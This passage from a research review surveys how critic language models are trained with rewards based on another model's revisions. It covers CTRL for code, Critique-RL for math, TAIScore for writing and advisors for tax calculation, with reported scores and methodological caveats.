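Self-critique and the supervised critic both barely helped Qwen. In a preliminary test, training by imitation had raised the accuracy of Qwen's verdicts from 51.8% to 80.6% but improved the revised answers by only half a point. Tang and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned to reach correct verdicts by shallow reasoning. Its verdicts may not have been good either. Qwen gets about 86% of these problems wrong, so if the test used its answers without selecting among them, a critic that rejected every answer would have scored about 86%.

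The score rose from 18.5 to 21.2 with the revision reward, but the critic also had 300 more steps of training. The researchers gave another copy the same extra steps with the judgment reward alone, and it reached 19.6. The revision reward therefore added about 1.6 points, or half a problem on a 30-problem exam. It added 1.3 points on the 2024 AIME and 2.1 on a set of olympiad problems, so the effect is probably real, but most of the improvement came from learning to judge.

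The reasoning model's total gain on the 2025 AIME was 7.2 points, about the same as Qwen's 6.8. It gained much less than Qwen on the 2024 AIME (5.2 points against 9.3) and on the olympiad problems (2.6 against 9.9). The last stage of training, which used the revision reward, lowered its scores very slightly on those two sets.

Tang and colleagues did not test direct refinement, so part of the gain might have come from any second attempt at the rejected solutions. During reinforcement learning, the average output of Qwen's critic also grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500, which is enough to solve many problems outright. The researchers had removed from the imitation data any critiques that risked giving away the solution, but neither reward penalizes a critic for giving it away during reinforcement learning.

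*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, attributes failures of self-critique partly to blind spots that the critic shares with the model that wrote the answer. RefCritic suggests that training can remove some of these blind spots, because its critic began as a copy of the solver. However, some of the improvement may come from the larger model's critiques.

### Self-critique in newer models

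Newer models are much better at using criticism than at finding their own mistakes. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities, and graded the answers against checklists. With direct refinement over five turns, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the prompt listed the checklist items that an answer had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%. That feedback states exactly what the grader will look for, which no real critic could do. But GPT-3 repaired only a third of its wrong lists even with gold critiques, so the ability to revise is much less of an obstacle now than it was for RL4F.

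Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, improved the results of five models without outside feedback. The largest gains were on logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a formula, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Mistral Large went from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. These gains came from direct refinement, though, in which the researchers simply asked the model for a revised answer.

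On harder questions the models did write a critique first, but the strongest ones gained little. Gemini 3 Pro Preview rose from 80.9% to 82.3% on open-ended reasoning problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 34.2% to 35.4% on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. It corrected 10.6% of its answers and changed 9.3% from right to wrong, and the net gain was not statistically significant. Stav and colleagues did not test whether a majority vote over several independent attempts would have done better for the same computing time, a comparison Huang and colleagues recommended in 2023.

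## Later critics rewarded by another model's revisions

In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained critics by rewarding them for the quality of another model's revisions. Four examples cover code, mathematics, writing and tax calculation. The papers on code and mathematics cite RL4F, but those on writing and tax calculation do not, so any resemblance to it may be a coincidence. None of the four critics uses PPO for training or ROUGE as its reward.

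### Code

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, present CTRL, a critic for programming problems. Programs are easier to score than summaries because unit tests can check whether a program gives the right outputs. The reward is 1 if the revised program passes every test, however it is written, and 0 otherwise, whereas RL4F's action plans had to resemble a reference.

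The task model stays fixed, as in RL4F, but the critic is larger. The task model is Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and the critic starts as a copy of it. The researchers chose that size because untrained critics with 7 billion parameters often made the programs worse.

Each critique contains an analysis, suggestions and a verdict on whether the program is correct. To produce example critiques without human writers, the researchers ran programs on the tests, gave the model the results as a hint, and asked it for a critique that didn't mention the hint. The supervised critic then learned to write such critiques without seeing the test results.

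For the reinforcement-learning stage, the researchers first tried PPO, but the value network's predictions were unstable. They suspect that a critique works or fails as a whole, which makes it hard for a network to learn which parts earned the reward. They switched to GRPO, which needs no predictions. The critic writes eight critiques of the same program, the task model revises the program once for each, and the advantage of critique i is

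A_i = (R_i − average of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

If two of the eight revisions pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two successful critiques each get an advantage of about +1.7, and the other six each get about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the critic learns nothing from that program.

The table gives results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. "Fixed" is the percentage of all problems where revision turned a wrong program into a right one, and "broken" is the reverse.

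| Source of critique | Fixed | Broken | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answers) | | | 7.88 |
| Self-critique | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Supervised critic | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
| CTRL | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |
| Self-critique with test results | 3.88 | 0.00 | 11.76 |

With CTRL, revision fixed 4.73% of programs and broke 0.85%, raising the share that were correct from 7.88% to 11.76%. The supervised critic fixed more programs than self-critique did, but it also broke more than a third of the programs that had worked, so the two had the same final accuracy. Reinforcement learning then raised the share fixed by 1.21 points and cut the share broken by 2.18 points. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement over the supervised critic therefore came from breaking fewer working programs, much as in RL4F's word sorting. Unlike RL4F on that task, CTRL also ended well above the first answers.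 It matched self-critique with test results, although it never saw those results.

The paper does not test direct refinement. Self-critique gained only half a point, which suggests that a second attempt alone would not achieve much, but that is a guess based on a different experiment.

The gains continued over several rounds, and the critic's verdict determined when to stop. After five rounds, the pass rate was 16.24% with CTRL and 9.21% with self-critique.

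CTRL's critiques also led to slower programs. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, the share of programs that ran out of time rose from 10.5% to 16.6%. One sample critique suggests why. The problem is to count the stretches of a string of 0s and 1s that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. Qwen's program was fast, but it double-counted stretches that met both conditions. The critique mentions this overlap, then recommends checking every stretch with nested loops, which is correct but slow. Subtracting the overlap would have kept the program fast. Speed affects the reward only when a program is slow enough to fail a test.

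### Mathematics

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, asked whether a revision reward is enough by itself. On grade-school math problems, they trained critics with three versions of it:

- 1 for a correct revision and 0 for a wrong one
- the same score minus the first answer's score
- 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 for a wrong revision

With either of the first two rewards, the critic became too cautious. The task model spoiled fewer right answers but corrected almost no additional wrong ones. The similar effects make sense because, for any given first answer, the two rewards differ only by a constant and so rank critiques in the same order. The last reward made the critic too aggressive. Correcting a wrong answer earns 1, while spoiling a right one forfeits only 0.2, so this reward favors demanding changes.

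Under each of the three rewards, the critic got better at recognizing either right or wrong answers and worse at recognizing the other kind. CTRL's results are consistent with this. Its supervised stage raised its discrimination score from 61.2 to 68.6, and reinforcement learning added only another half point.

Critique-RL therefore trains discrimination directly. In the first stage, the critic earns 1 for a correct verdict on the first answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and revisions play no part. In the second stage, the quantity to maximize is

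R(revision) + β₁ × (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) − β₂ × (drift from the first-stage critic)

The last two terms are meant to preserve the critic's ability to discriminate while it learns to give useful advice. The paper gives β₁ as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another, but reports that the results are not sensitive to it. The algorithm, RLOO, resembles GRPO.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH competition problems. The CTRL row is for a critic that Xi's team trained with CTRL's method on their own mathematics data.

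| Source of critique | Correct answers (%) | Correct verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (first answers) | 36.9 | |
| Supervised critic | 44.2 | 66.5 |
| CTRL | 46.1 | 69.3 |
| Critique-RL, first stage only | 45.9 | 78.7 |
| Critique-RL, both stages | 48.6 | 82.8 |

After the first stage, the critic's verdicts were far more accurate than CTRL's, but the revised answers were no better, so accurate verdicts alone are not enough, at least on these problems. When the researchers used only the second stage, the score was 47.6%, so most of the benefit comes from rewarding verdicts and revisions together.

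The supervised critic produced the largest gain in the table, from 36.9% to 44.2%, though it had achieved almost nothing in CTRL. The reason may be the task model, which Xi's team fine-tuned on about 22,000 worked solutions and 12,000 revisions that followed critiques, then froze before training any critic. This fine-tuning should help the model make better use of any critique, but it requires permission to train the task model, and RL4F was designed to work without that permission. The paper also doesn't report direct refinement, so some of the 7.3-point gain may come from the second attempt itself.

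The paper also compares its critic with sampling many answers. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the answering model directly, without a critic. It solved 49.8% of the MATH problems with one answer and 56.8% with a majority vote over twelve. The critic and its fixed task model reached 58.4% with one answer, one critique and one revision, while SCoRe's self-correction training reached 56.5%. The critic thus did better than the twelve-answer vote, but it led SCoRe by only 1.9 points, and SCoRe doesn't need a second model.

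### Writing

Some tasks, such as writing a short story, have no unit tests or answer key to score a revision against. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), which cites RL4F, used a judge model to compare each revision with the first answer, and rewarded the critic by the share of revisions the judge preferred. On MATH, direct refinement without a critique raised the task models' average from 17.1% to 22.9%, while critiques from a trained Llama-3-8B raised it to 32.3%. The critic may have supplied some of the mathematics, since some of the task models were older and weaker than it was.

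*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* raises the problem that a judge's preference still doesn't show that the critique caused the improvement. Its reward is the Targeted Actionable Improvement Score (TAIScore). A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, reads the instruction, the first answer, the critique and the revision together. It rates the critique's validity, how far the task model followed it, the improvement in the aspect it criticized, and faithfulness to the instruction. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the only score GRPO uses. No formula combines the four ratings, which are there to make the judge consider each point before it gives the overall score.

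The paper also has this literature's most careful test of whether a critique's content matters. Qwen3-8B wrote answers to the tasks in the WritingBench benchmark and scored 72.33 on average. It then revised the same answers with only the feedback changing.

| Feedback | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| No critique | 0.97 |
| Generic critique | 1.01 |
| TAIScore critique of a different answer | 0.55 |
| Critique from untrained gpt-oss-120B | 1.49 |
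| Critique from a critic trained on outcome alone | 2.11 |
| TAIScore critique of the right answer | 2.78 |

Simply asking for an improvement accounts for about a third of the full gain. The shuffled critiques, which the researchers took from the same critic but paired with different answers, did worse than no critique. They had the same style and kind of detail as the correctly paired ones, so the remaining gain must depend on a critique's comments on the particular answer.

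The critic trained on outcome alone is the closest to RL4F. It beat the generic critique by 1.1 points, and the TAIScore critic beat it by another 0.67. Part of that 0.67 may come from the reward scales. The outcome reward had only three values (better, equal and worse), and GRPO gets no training signal when all four critiques in a group earn the same reward. A ten-point scale should produce fewer such ties.

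These gains depend on how gpt-oss-120B scores writing quality, and the same model supplied the reward. To check the reward, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions. In pairs that neither model scored as a tie, both gave the higher score to the same revision 78% of the time.

Another experiment helps explain why the large untrained critic did so poorly. Critiques from Qwen3-32B got higher quality ratings than those from Qwen3-8B, but the task model, also Qwen3-8B, followed them less closely when revising. For a martial-arts story, the smaller critic suggested adding a former rival and giving the mentor a bigger role, and the task model made most of the changes. The larger critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending, and the task model could make only parts of it.

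### Tax calculation

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, call their critic an advisor. In its basic form, it advises the task model before the task model answers, like the hint-writing model of Li and colleagues, whom they cite. For tax calculation, they got better results by letting the task model answer first and then revise with the advice, as in RL4F. They skip RL4F's supervised stage and train an ordinary Qwen model as the advisor through GRPO alone.

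The problems come from the RuleArena benchmark. Each problem gives a taxpayer's details and the full filing instructions, and the task is to calculate the tax owed or refunded. The reward is 1 for the correct amount and 0 otherwise. The researchers used only the easiest level, with 75 problems for training and 25 for testing.

GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% of problems right alone, 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with a trained one. About half of the 24.8-point improvement from training only undid the harm the untrained advisor had done. The net gain of 12 points equals three problems out of 25. Since 64.8% of 25 is not a whole number, the scores must be averages over repeated runs, but repeating the same 25 problems is weak evidence of how the advisor would do on others.

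The researchers did not test a second attempt without advice, so it is unknown how much of the 12 points came from trying again. The advisor may also have done some of the calculation itself, since its output could run to 16,384 tokens, enough to work through a simple tax return.

On MATH-500, a subset of the MATH problems, an advisor did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's performance. Asawa and colleagues think the model already contained whatever knowledge the advisor could have learned. Tax problems may suit an advisor better because they all follow the same rules, and a model that misapplies a rule once is likely to do so again.

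### Using a critic with a different task model

Providers withdraw models, as OpenAI did with the one RL4F used, so it matters whether a critic works with a model it wasn't trained with. Training with one model and then switching to another can also save money. Asawa and colleagues estimate that training an advisor with 20 passes over 200 problems, and eight pieces of advice per problem on each pass, takes 32,000 calls to the task model. Those calls would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model, so they trained with cheap models and then switched to more expensive ones.

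| Task | Critic trained with | Critic used with | Alone (%) | With critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Qwen2.5-Coder | GPT-4o | 20.61 | 23.03 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder | GPT-4o | 32.32 | 33.39 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 79.14 | 80.34 |
| Taxes | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.2 | 67.2 | 85.6 |

The score rose in every row, but on LiveCodeBench CTRL's training had made the critic less useful. GPT-4o scored lower with the trained critic than with the untrained Qwen model, whose critiques brought it to 35.36%. With its own critiques, GPT-4o reached 34.82%. On taxes, GPT-5.2 gained more than GPT-4.1 mini had, perhaps because a stronger model can use the same advice better. However, the test used the same 25 problems.

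A critic still seems to work best with the model it trained with. TAIScore trained three critics, each for a different task model, then used each critic's advice to produce revisions for training Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B improved by 3.63 points with its own critic, 2.75 with the one for Qwen3-4B and 2.29 with the one for Llama-3.2-3B.

A weak critic can sometimes help a stronger model even without a revision reward. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a 3.8-billion-parameter model criticize a 14-billion-parameter one. The larger model's score rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on following instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on graduate-level science questions.

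In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) train a model to read ten of a task model's attempts and write one prompt for all later questions, which avoids running a critic on every answer. After training with gpt-oss-20b, it wrote prompts that raised the larger gpt-oss-120b's score on a set of puzzles by 12.3 points. Its prompts lowered the average scores of GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 26B by two or three points.
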